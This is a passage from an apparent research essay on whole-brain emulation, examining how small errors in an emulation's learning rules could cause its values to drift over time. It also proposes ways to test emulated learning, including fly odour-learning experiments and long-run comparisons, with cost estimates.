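In 2004 David Redish used the prediction-error equation to explain addiction. Normally, learning stops once the brain expects a reward accurately, because the error falls to zero. But addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the brain expects. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes his model as an extension of the standard equation. For a single reward, it simplifies to

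δ = max(r − V + D, D),

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. The error can never fall below D, so the learned value keeps rising.

Suppose that r is 1, D is 0.2 and α is 0.1. The learned value of an ordinary reward levels off at 1. The learned value of the drug passes 1 after 18 uses and reaches about 2.7 after 100 uses and about 20.7 after 1,000, although the drug is no more rewarding than before.

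If a builder's mistake added 0.2 to every prediction error, and those errors had no lower limit, the value would settle at 1.2, because the brain would come to expect the extra 0.2 and that expectation would cancel it. The size of a mistake in the dopamine signal therefore matters less than whether normal learning can cancel it.

The evidence for Redish's account is mixed. *Disordered gambling* reports that dopamine responds to both the cue and the drug in animals taking cocaine, as the model requires, but that results in people are less clear. It also notes that gambling involves similar processes without any drug. Redish's model also predicts that a rat that has learned that one signal means cocaine is coming will still learn about a second signal that appears with it, because the error never reaches zero. Normally, the rat should learn little about the second signal. When Leigh Panlilio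 and colleagues tested this prediction in 2007, the first signal did reduce learning about the second.

The model is therefore at best an incomplete account of addiction. But it shows that a small, constant fault in a teaching signal can make one desire grow without limit, and a software error could produce that fault even if cocaine does not.

### Antidepressants and chronic stress

Changes in other brain chemicals can affect personality and moral judgement. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues reported a trial in which 240 adults with depression received the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. People on paroxetine became less neurotic and more extraverted. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved as much, they reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. The drug therefore seems to have altered personality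 directly as well as by improving mood.

Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, which acts on serotonin, made healthy volunteers more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several. Because the effect appeared within hours, it probably reflected the brain's current chemical state more than anything the volunteers had learned. So an emulation with the wrong serotonin level might make different moral judgements than the person it was copied from, even on its first day.

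A 2023 experiment by Christelle Langley and colleagues is closer to a change in learning. They gave 66 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a related drug, escitalopram, for at least three weeks. Rewards and punishments had less influence on the choices of those who took the drug. If an emulation were this insensitive for years, its preferences might stop adjusting properly to what happened to it.

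Stress can shift control of behavior from goals to habits. In 2009 Eduardo Dias-Ferreira and colleagues subjected rats to several weeks of unpredictable stress. Afterwards the rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Neurons in circuits for goal-directed action had shrunk, while those in a region that supports habits had grown. José Miguel Soares and colleagues later found that medical students preparing for a major exam also kept choosing rewards they no longer wanted. The effect was gone when the students were retested after a stress-free period.

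Here the learning rules were presumably normal but the circumstances were unusual, so a builder who got every rule right could still change an emulation's behaviour by overworking it.

### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Agonists affect the forward dynamics as well as learning, changing how neurons respond from the first dose. The disorders often fade after patients stop taking the drug. If altered learning were the whole explanation, the learned wants should persist until new experience replaced them. Some of the behaviour therefore probably depends on the drug being present, though nobody knows how much. In an emulation whose only fault was in its update rules, correcting the rules would not reverse the changes they had already made to its weights.

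Drugs act on particular receptors, whereas a wrong learning rule might affect one type of synapse or all of them, including synapses in circuits that help a person notice and resist a harmful urge. A patient's brain also compensates for a drug through mechanisms that work properly, but the emulation's versions of those mechanisms could be wrong too.

The human cases may therefore understate the danger, but they could also overstate it. Parkinson's patients have damaged dopamine systems, and doctors increase the doses until movement improves, so the disturbance may be much larger than a careful builder's error. These cases show that a coherent, intelligent adult can acquire new wants after a chemical change to the brain, but they don't show how large an error in a learning rule would have to be to have the same effect.

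### How small errors build up

As an invented example, let E be the percentage by which one of the emulation's values, such as its reluctance to break a promise, differs from what it would have been under the correct rules. Each day the faulty rule adds a bias b and a random error ε:

E(t+1) = E(t) + b + ε(t).

After t days, the bias has added up to bt. The random errors partly cancel, so their typical size is s√t, where s is their typical size on one day. Now suppose that something pulls the value back towards a set point over R days:

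E(t+1) = E(t) + b + ε(t) − [E(t) − E*]/R.

E* is the error in the set point. If the set point is right, E* is zero, the error from bias settles at bR and the random error settles at about s√(R/2). The table uses a bias of 0.01 per cent a day, a random error of 1 per cent a day and, for the last two columns, a restoring time of 30 days.

| Subjective time | Bias, uncorrected | Random error, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Random error, corrected |
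|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 1 year | 3.7% | 19% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 37% | 60% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

Like independent scanning errors, the random error mostly cancels if the value depends on many synapses. With 10,000 synapses, it shrinks from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, while a shared bias stays at 37 per cent.

Even an error of that size may not change what the emulation does. Suppose it values keeping a promise at 100 and the gain from breaking it at 70. It would still keep the promise if the first value fell by 20 per cent, but not if it fell by 37 per cent. The emulation could therefore seem reliable for years and then break a promise for the first time on an ordinary day.

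A restoring force helps only if its set point is correct. If the set point is 20 per cent too low, an emulation that starts with the correct value will be about 13 per cent off after a month and 19 per cent off after three. After that, the force maintains the error and counteracts any change from experience that would reduce it.

It is also unclear what would supply such a force. Homeostatic plasticity stabilizes levels of activity, but nothing suggests that it stabilizes a value like honesty. Old memories, friends and the consequences of bad choices may correct changes in values to some extent. But emulations choose many of their own experiences, which can weaken the correction. Jerker Denrell and James March called a version of this the hot stove effect in 2001. Somebody who wrongly comes to dislike something avoids it, and so never discovers the mistake. An emulation that undervalued an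 old friend, for example, might stop visiting and miss the experiences that would have corrected its view.

Some errors could reinforce themselves. For example, an emulation that overvalues gambling might gamble more and so come to overvalue it further. If the existing error grew by 0.1 per cent of its own size each day, the same daily bias would produce a total error of about 370 per cent after ten years, instead of 37 per cent.

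Running an emulation faster makes all of this happen sooner. At five times human speed, which is about the practical limit at first according to the 2026 memo on the feasibility of emulation, ten subjective years pass in two calendar years. Corrections that depend on people outside do not speed up. If friends or colleagues take 30 calendar days to correct a mistake, 150 subjective days pass for the emulation, and the errors settle at 1.5 per cent for the bias and 8.7 per cent for the random part.

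A simple way to stop errors from building up is to run only short-lived copies, each started from the same archived state. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. A copy that runs for a day can't accumulate more than a day of error or experience, so this approach doesn't suit anyone who wants an emulation to be a continuing person.

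### Would an emulation drift or correct itself?

The 2026 memo predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble someone after chronic drug exposure. It would not necessarily be incoherent, and would be recognizably the same person, but its learning, emotional control and personality would be altered. Worse errors might push it into states that no living brain can reach. The memo bases this on the effects of antidepressants, sedatives, lost sleep and small genetic differences. It contrasts these effects with cases of patients who can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue.

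I think the conclusion is plausible, but the contrast is too simple. Sedatives and antidepressants also alter forward dynamics, so they don't show that update rules are more sensitive than forward dynamics. And some brain injuries do change values. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can alter social behaviour and moral judgement while leaving intelligence intact.

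Others have argued, mostly in informal discussions, that intermediate cases are unlikely. On this view, small errors in a poor emulation would compound so quickly that anyone could notice a problem within minutes. In a good emulation, negative feedback would suppress the errors, and it would behave like the original indefinitely.

This seems reasonable for voltages and firing rates, which real neurons regulate, but much less convincing for values. The two mirror-image rules described earlier kept firing rates at the same level but learned sequences in opposite directions, so feedback on activity does not protect against learning the wrong thing. The Parkinson's patients are also examples of the supposedly unlikely middle, since many remained coherent for months or years on their medication before their new behaviour appeared.

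Another response is that divergence is normal. Even perfect copies of a brain would become different over time, so no sensible idea of personal identity can require them to stay the same. People's personalities also change without any fault in their learning rules. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies to measure how well people kept their position relative to others on personality traits over about seven years. The correlation was 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

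Pointing to ordinary human variation is a good answer to someone who demands an exact match, but it doesn't remove the concern about trust. If many copies of an honest person ran under the correct rules, they would end up with different memories and somewhat different opinions, and most would presumably still be honest. A biased rule could make nearly all of them less honest, and ordinary variation wouldn't excuse that.

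*Alignment as uploading with more steps* expects that a one-time copy would tend to drift away from its original's state of mind unless somebody took countermeasures, though its author is confident that a typical emulation would still care at least a little about its original. To keep serving the original's goals, the emulation would have to keep studying the original. This drift can happen without any error, because the two live different lives. A wrong learning rule would add to it, and might also distort what the emulation learned about the original.

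### Growing inflexible with age

Hanson argues that even a correct emulation would become less flexible over time, because brains, like other complex systems, lose flexibility as they adapt to particular environments. He expects that within a few subjective centuries, emulations could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, points out that faster emulations would reach this stage sooner. Three hundred subjective years would take less than four months at a thousand times human speed, but 60 years at five times human speed.

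An emulation can become less flexible without its values being corrupted. Hanson expects older emulations to prefer peace to excitement and to be more trusting, more agreeable and less inclined to lie or commit crimes. A rigid mind might keep its values better than a flexible one, but the danger is that it would keep applying them to a world that had changed, much like an emulation whose faulty rules stopped it from revising old memories.

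Nobody can check the claim about centuries, because no human has lived that long. Older people learn new things more slowly, but their cells have also aged, and an emulation's cells would not have to age. Artificial neural networks offer some support for Hanson. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained with standard methods on one task after another gradually lost the ability to learn. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented this. If brains have a similar way of staying flexible, an emulation would have it only if the builder included it.

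In Benna and Fusi's model of complex synapses, a synapse can keep learning indefinitely, but a memory fades quickly once it is older than the timescale of the synapse's slowest variable. If evolution produced synapses whose slowest variables last for a human lifetime, an emulation aged 300 might still learn well but have lost most of what the original person knew. Its values could then change even if every learning rule was correct.

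### Telling error apart from experience

An emulation whose values never changed would be a poor copy of a person. People become more patient after raising children, or lose faith in a political party that has lied to them. An emulation's values should change in the same way the original's would have after the same experiences.

Let v₀ be the emulation's values at the start and X everything it goes through. Let v(X, f) be the values that X would produce under the person's true rules, f, and v(X, f̂) the values that it produces under the emulation's rules, f̂. The total change is then

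v(X, f̂) − v₀ = [v(X, f) − v₀] + [v(X, f̂) − v(X, f)].

The first bracket is the change caused by experience and reflection, and the second is the change caused by error. Because learning is partly random, both have to be averages over many runs. Values are also not really single numbers, so this is more a definition than something anyone could calculate.

Changes that come from experience would usually have been different if events had been different, while a biased learning rule tends to push an emulation in the same direction whatever happens. Suppose a person who used to lend money freely stops after a friend fails to repay a large loan. If an emulation of that person does the same, it has learned from experience. If it also stops when every friend repays, something is probably wrong with its learning rules.

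In practice the two mix. A small error alters a choice, the choice leads to different experiences, and correct learning from those experiences alters the values further. With the loan, an emulation that was slightly too trusting might lend to less reliable people, lose more money and end up more suspicious than the original would have been. The formula takes X as given, so it would count much of this change as the result of ordinary experience, even though an error started it.

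An emulation's endorsement of its new values, even after careful thought, doesn't settle whether a faulty learning rule produced them, because that rule would also have shaped the mind judging them. Somebody who has come to love gambling, for example, can give sincere reasons for it. Disapproval is more informative, since an emulation that dislikes what it now wants has kept at least some of its earlier values.

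A faithful emulation could still develop bad values. Some people would have become addicted, bitter or cruel if they had lived another fifty years, and a perfect emulation of them might do the same. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions an upload that runs 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. That could happen even with flawless learning rules, because no human mind has ever had to cope with such isolation. Correct rules would make an emulation as trustworthy as the original person would have been in its place, but nobody knows how trustworthy a person would be while living for centuries inside a computer.

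## Testing whether an emulation learns as its original would

A builder would want to know whether an emulation's learning rules are correct, even though correct rules would not guarantee good values. Most tests of brain models last seconds or minutes, and an emulation with frozen synaptic weights could pass them. These tests can't distinguish correct rules from wrong rules or no rules, so passing them is no evidence that the emulation will learn as the original would have.

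### Seconds, days and years

Zanichelli and colleagues treat learning horizon as observable from outside and plasticity as an internal property. A model could therefore have full plasticity and still match its original for only a few seconds.

The table applies their learning-horizon scale to the processes and faults described in earlier sections.

| Learning horizon | What starts to matter | A fault that could first appear |
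|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Ongoing activity, short-term plasticity | Runaway firing |
| Days | Long-term potentiation and depression, tagging, sleep | New memories that vanish overnight |
| Years | Synapse turnover, slow variables inside synapses, accumulated reward learning | Loss of old memories, biased values |

A day is 8,640 times as long as a ten-second test, and ten years is about 3,650 times as long as a day. The field has no agreed way to test an emulation over the longer periods. Its first standard benchmarks measure how well a model predicts future neural activity from past recordings and the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

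### Tests designed for people

Linssen and Koene propose giving a human emulation a large set of standard psychological tests and comparing its scores with the original person's. The scores should match even where the original's are low, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same reasoning, the emulation of a slow learner should learn slowly.

Most of the tests they mention, such as vocabulary, mental rotation and planning, measure abilities that the person already had. A few have more to do with memory or learning:

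| Test | What the person does | What it can show about learning |
|---|---|---|
| N-back | Decides whether each item matches the one N places earlier | Very little, because it needs only working memory |
| Delayed matching | Picks out a figure seen earlier | Depends on the delay |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Works out a sorting rule from feedback, then adapts when the rule changes | Adjustment over minutes |
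| Rey–Osterrieth figure | Redraws a complex figure from memory | New memory, if the delay is long enough |
| Personal memories | Recalls events from their own life | Whether old memories survived the scan |

Even passing the card-sorting test might not require lasting changes in synapses. Artificial networks with fixed weights can adapt to new feedback by holding the current rule in their ongoing activity, and an emulation with fixed weights might do the same.

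Some of these tests would be much more useful with longer delays. An emulation could study a set of figures, then try to recognize a different subset of them after ten seconds, an hour, a day and a month. Repeating a test would also measure learning, because people usually improve with practice, an effect psychologists normally treat as a nuisance. An emulation that gained nothing from a session the week before would probably have a fault in its plasticity.

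Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests directly after the upload. They expect personality, needs and goals to shift as someone adjusts to life without a biological body, which would make later comparisons harder to interpret. Early tests are sensible for checking the scan and the forward dynamics, but errors in the update rules will not have had time to build up. To catch those errors, the builder would have to repeat the tests for months, even though it would be harder to tell them apart from the effects of adjustment.

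They also recommend measuring the network directly, for example its firing rates, the intervals between spikes and the correlations between neurons. Simulations advance in small time steps, and steps that are too long can make neurons fire together artificially. A builder could run two copies with different step lengths and compare their weights after a simulated month. If the copies differed by more than chance would explain, the software would be affecting what the emulation learned.

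### Synthetic brains with known answers

Researchers can also test a reconstruction method on an artificial brain, where the correct answer is known. The Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit where Linssen and Koene work, is developing a competition to do this. According to Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, its software grows virtual brain tissue around a circuit that performs a known function, then produces the kind of data a laboratory would collect from real tissue. Entrants have to work out the circuit from the data. Carboncopies compares the structure and responses of each entry with those of the hidden circuit and reports the errors to the entrant.

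The competition was still approaching its launch in December 2025, when Carboncopies (2025) said that no validated working model of any brain existed, even one with a few hundred neurons.

The Challenge's description doesn't mention plasticity, but its organizers could add it by giving the hidden circuit a learning rule. Entrants would receive a scan from day 0 and some short recordings, and would predict the circuit's weights and behaviour on day 30. The organizers could then run the true circuit and each reconstruction from the same state, with the same inputs and the same random noise. No experiment on a living brain allows such a clean comparison. The organizers could also introduce errors of known size into the rule and measure how long each takes to affect behaviour.

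Failure on synthetic tissue would be a strong reason to distrust a method, but success would be weaker evidence that the method works on real tissue, because real synapses may use mechanisms that the simulator lacks. An entrant who assumed the same type of equation as the organizers used in the simulator would also have an unfair advantage.

### A test with fly odour learning

Small animals offer a more realistic test, because researchers can measure an animal's learning before the scan and the emulation's afterwards. Fruit flies are a good choice because their brains are small enough to map and laboratories have trained the flies with odours for decades.

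*Aberrant dopaminergic activity during consolidation causes age-related memory generalization in Drosophila* describes a typical test of odour memory. About 100 flies smell one odour for a minute while receiving 12 electric shocks. After 45 seconds of clean air, they smell a second odour for a minute without shocks. Later they choose between the two odours in a T-shaped maze. The performance index is the share of flies that choose the safe odour minus the share that choose the shocked one, so if 80 out of 100 flies choose the safe odour, the index is 0.6.

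This index describes a group, but an emulation is a copy of one fly. An index of 0.6 could mean that every fly has an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly. It could also mean that 60 flies always choose correctly and the other 40 guess. The test therefore has to measure flies individually, over many choices. A possible design is as follows:

1. Train 200 flies of the same strain, age and sex to avoid one of two odours, octanol or methylcyclohexanol. Let each fly make 20 choices without shocks.
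2. Preserve and scan three of them: a slow learner, an average one and a fast one.
3. Check that each emulation avoids the odour its original learned to avoid. This tests the scan more than the learning rules.
4. Train the emulations and the remaining flies on two new odours, isoamyl acetate and benzaldehyde. Half receive ten sessions with 15-minute rests (spaced training), and half receive ten without rests (massed training).
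5. Measure retention after two minutes, three hours, one day and four days.
6. For extinction, present the shocked odour ten times without shocks to another group that has had spaced training. Test some of these flies immediately and others a day later, when part of the avoidance may have returned.

Half the flies should learn with the two odours' roles swapped, in case flies already prefer one of them. *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species* does this and averages the two groups to obtain each score. Each measurement also needs different living flies, because choosing between the odours without shocks can weaken the memory. An emulation can instead start every test from the same saved state.

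Comparing an emulation with the spread among living flies is difficult because individual flies' scores vary widely. Suppose the average index a day after training is 0.4. With only 20 choices per fly, chance gives each score a standard error of about 0.2. If the flies' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15, the combined standard deviation is 0.25, and the usual range of two standard deviations around the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. An emulation with no memory would score 0, which is within the range counted as normal.

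Differences between conditions are more informative. The same emulated fly can go through both spaced and massed training from the same starting state, so its individual peculiarities largely cancel. Living flies remember longer after spaced training than after massed training. An emulation should show a similar difference one day and four days after training, and a similar pattern of loss and recovery in the extinction test. Living flies are cheap, so a laboratory could train 2,000 instead of 200 to measure these differences very precisely.

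Scans would be the main expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping recent larval zebrafish brains cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a fly brain with 140,000 neurons would cost about $14 million, and mapping three would cost about $42 million.

### The digital sphinx

An emulated fly could pass even this test for the wrong reason, as Brunton's group showed by making a virtual fly walk with a worm's connectome. In *The digital sphinx*, which *eLife* published with its reviews in 2026, the group kept the worm network's connections fixed. They used deep reinforcement learning to train only the artificial networks that linked the worm neurons to the virtual body, rewarding movements that resembled those of real flies.

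The group attributed all the learning to the translators. Almost any fixed network with enough varied activity can supply signals that a trained network can turn into useful movements, an idea called reservoir computing. The group suggested that randomly connected neurons would have worked equally well, but had not tested this. An *eLife* reviewer asked for that comparison and one with the worm's connections shuffled.

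Another reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the translators may have adapted a real rhythm from the worm circuit. This might be much harder for behaviour such as visual navigation. The reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered the problem from the model's results if they had not already known about it.

If a model is said to learn, its builder should stop training the translators before the test begins. The builder should also run a copy with frozen weights through the same training. If that copy improves as much as the others, the improvement does not come from long-term plasticity in the emulated brain.

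Behavioural tests can also miss errors in parts of the brain that hardly affect behaviour. Eon Systems calls the visual activity in its embodied fly somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does. A test of that fly's walking or feeding could give the same result even if its visual system were badly wrong.

### Tests that an imitation would probably fail

If the builder tuned the learning rule to match the living flies' retention curve, the test has to use a disturbance that was not used in the tuning. The builder would freeze the rule, record what the emulation does under the disturbance, and only then look at the results from living flies.

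Reversal learning would be a good test. In *Rpd3/CoRest-mediated activity-dependent transcription regulates the flexibility in memory updating in Drosophila*, flies had spaced training, then another session in which the odours swapped roles. An emulation whose synapses are too rigid might remember the first lesson perfectly but fail to learn the reversal.

Blocking the production of new proteins would test consolidation more directly. *Long-term memory requires sequential protein synthesis* traces the need for new proteins to three groups of neurons that carry signals out of the mushroom body. Switching off emulated protein production in those neurons should therefore damage the long-term memory that spaced training produces but leave initial learning mostly intact. If the memory survived, the emulation would be storing it in some other way.

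Sleep loss and drugs are useful tests because they affect learning through chemistry that a simple imitation leaves out. Researchers could keep flies awake after training and test their memory the next day. For drugs, they could follow the procedure in *TORC2*, where flies feed for an hour on a sugar solution with or without the drug and begin training half an hour later. The equivalent in the emulation would be to change the molecule the drug acts on. If the model doesn't include that molecule, the builder cannot run the test, which shows one of the model's limits.

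Shuffling an emulation's connections provides a separate control for the wiring. If the emulation still learns just as well, its performance doesn't depend on having the right connectome. This test needs care in flies, where the connections that carry odour signals into the mushroom body appear to be largely random, so shuffling them should do little harm.

Finally, the builder can compare firing rates and synapse sizes with those of living animals throughout a long run. This may reveal a fault before behaviour changes, for instance if more and more synapses reach their maximum strength. But swapping all the weights at random among the synapses would destroy the memories and leave the distribution of sizes unchanged, so the builder also has to track how long individual synapses last and how much they change.

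None of this proves the rule is correct, since different rules can give the same results in every test so far. But it does make passing much harder for a trained imitation.

### When there is no living original

Researchers can test a fly emulation against living flies of the same strain, but scanning a human brain destroys the only brain that could have shown how that person would have changed. The builder of a human emulation therefore has to combine several weaker comparisons.

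Records from before the scan can show how the person learned. Suppose someone studies 40 pairs of words and remembers 60 per cent of them a week later. The typical chance error is about 8 percentage points for one session and 2.5 for the average of ten. With ten sessions on record, an emulation that averaged 45 per cent would look suspicious, but a average of 57 per cent could be chance. Similar records could cover motor practice, responses to lost sleep and choices about money. The builder should leave some of these records out of the fitting, as with the flies.

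Records can't show what the person would have wanted ten years later. They also come from someone with a biological body, who in many cases will have been old or ill. If the emulation learns better than the records show the person did, the learning rules might be wrong, or the person might just no longer be in pain.

Several runs from the same state would show how much of a change is due to chance. In the earlier example of value change, a faulty rule added a bias of 0.01 per cent a day, while random error added 1 per cent a day. In a single run, the bias would take 40,000 days, or about 110 years, to exceed twice the typical random error. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces the random error tenfold, so the bias would pass the same threshold after 400 days.

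This calculation assumes that the builder knows the average change the correct rules would have produced, and the builder can't learn this from more runs of the same emulation. Each run might also be a person with moral claims of its own. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about the moral status of uploads.

Long-term studies of people provide a rough standard. The table's seven-year correlations come from Roberts and DelVecchio, and its 50-year figures come from a 2019 study by Rodica Damian and colleagues, who compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in high school and half a century later. If r is the correlation between two measurements, the typical change in a person's position relative to others is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations.

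| Starting age | Interval | Correlation | Typical change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7 years | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 50 to 70 | 7 years | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| High school | 50 years | 0.31 | 1.17 |

The last correlation is corrected for measurement error. The others probably overstate real change, because people's answers vary a little even from week to week.

For one person, this standard is very loose. A 60-year-old who was more agreeable than 84 per cent of people could become less agreeable than two-thirds of them within seven years and still be within the normal range. The standard is more useful for a group. If a builder emulated 50 people in that age range, the typical error in their average change should be only about 0.1 standard deviations. If the group became less agreeable by 0.3 standard deviations while living people of the same age hardly changed on average,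 likely explanations would include a shared fault in the learning rules and the new surroundings.

Personality traits are also an imperfect substitute for values. An emulation could stay as sociable and careful as before but come to care much less about keeping its promises.

### The cost of running it for years

Long tests need plasticity switched on, so they take more memory and computation. Adding long-term plasticity would roughly double the computation and double the memory for each synapse from about 16 to 32 bytes, according to rough estimates in the 2026 memo on the feasibility of emulation. For 170 trillion synapses, the memory would rise from 2.7 to about 5.4 petabytes.

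Memory is the main constraint. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so software can avoid much computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, but it still has to store the state of every idle synapse. The memo estimates that a human emulation running at natural speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The lower end of that range is doubtful for an emulation that has to learn, because it assumes that the builder can delete many of the weakest synapses. In Bi and Poo's experiment, only weak connections grew stronger. Deleting weak synapses might hardly affect the emulation's behaviour on the first day but leave it much less able to learn.

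Even the upper end requires storing many numbers at reduced precision. Near a weight of 1, these numbers are spaced about 0.001 apart, so rounding would erase any change smaller than half that. With Bi and Poo's constants, a pair of spikes 60 milliseconds apart changes the weight by only about 0.0003. Keeping the plasticity variables at full precision would avoid much of this problem but raise the total to about 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 processors.

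The memo's central figure is 20,000 processors per emulation, which costs $40,000 an hour at $2 per processor-hour. At five times natural speed, that is $8,000 per subjective hour. The 100 runs of 400 subjective days would cost about $7.7 billion and take 80 calendar days on two million processors.

Testing a fly emulation would cost far less. The fly's 50 million synaptic connections, at 32 bytes each, would take up 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor. A laboratory could run the test many times for a small fraction of what it paid for the scans.
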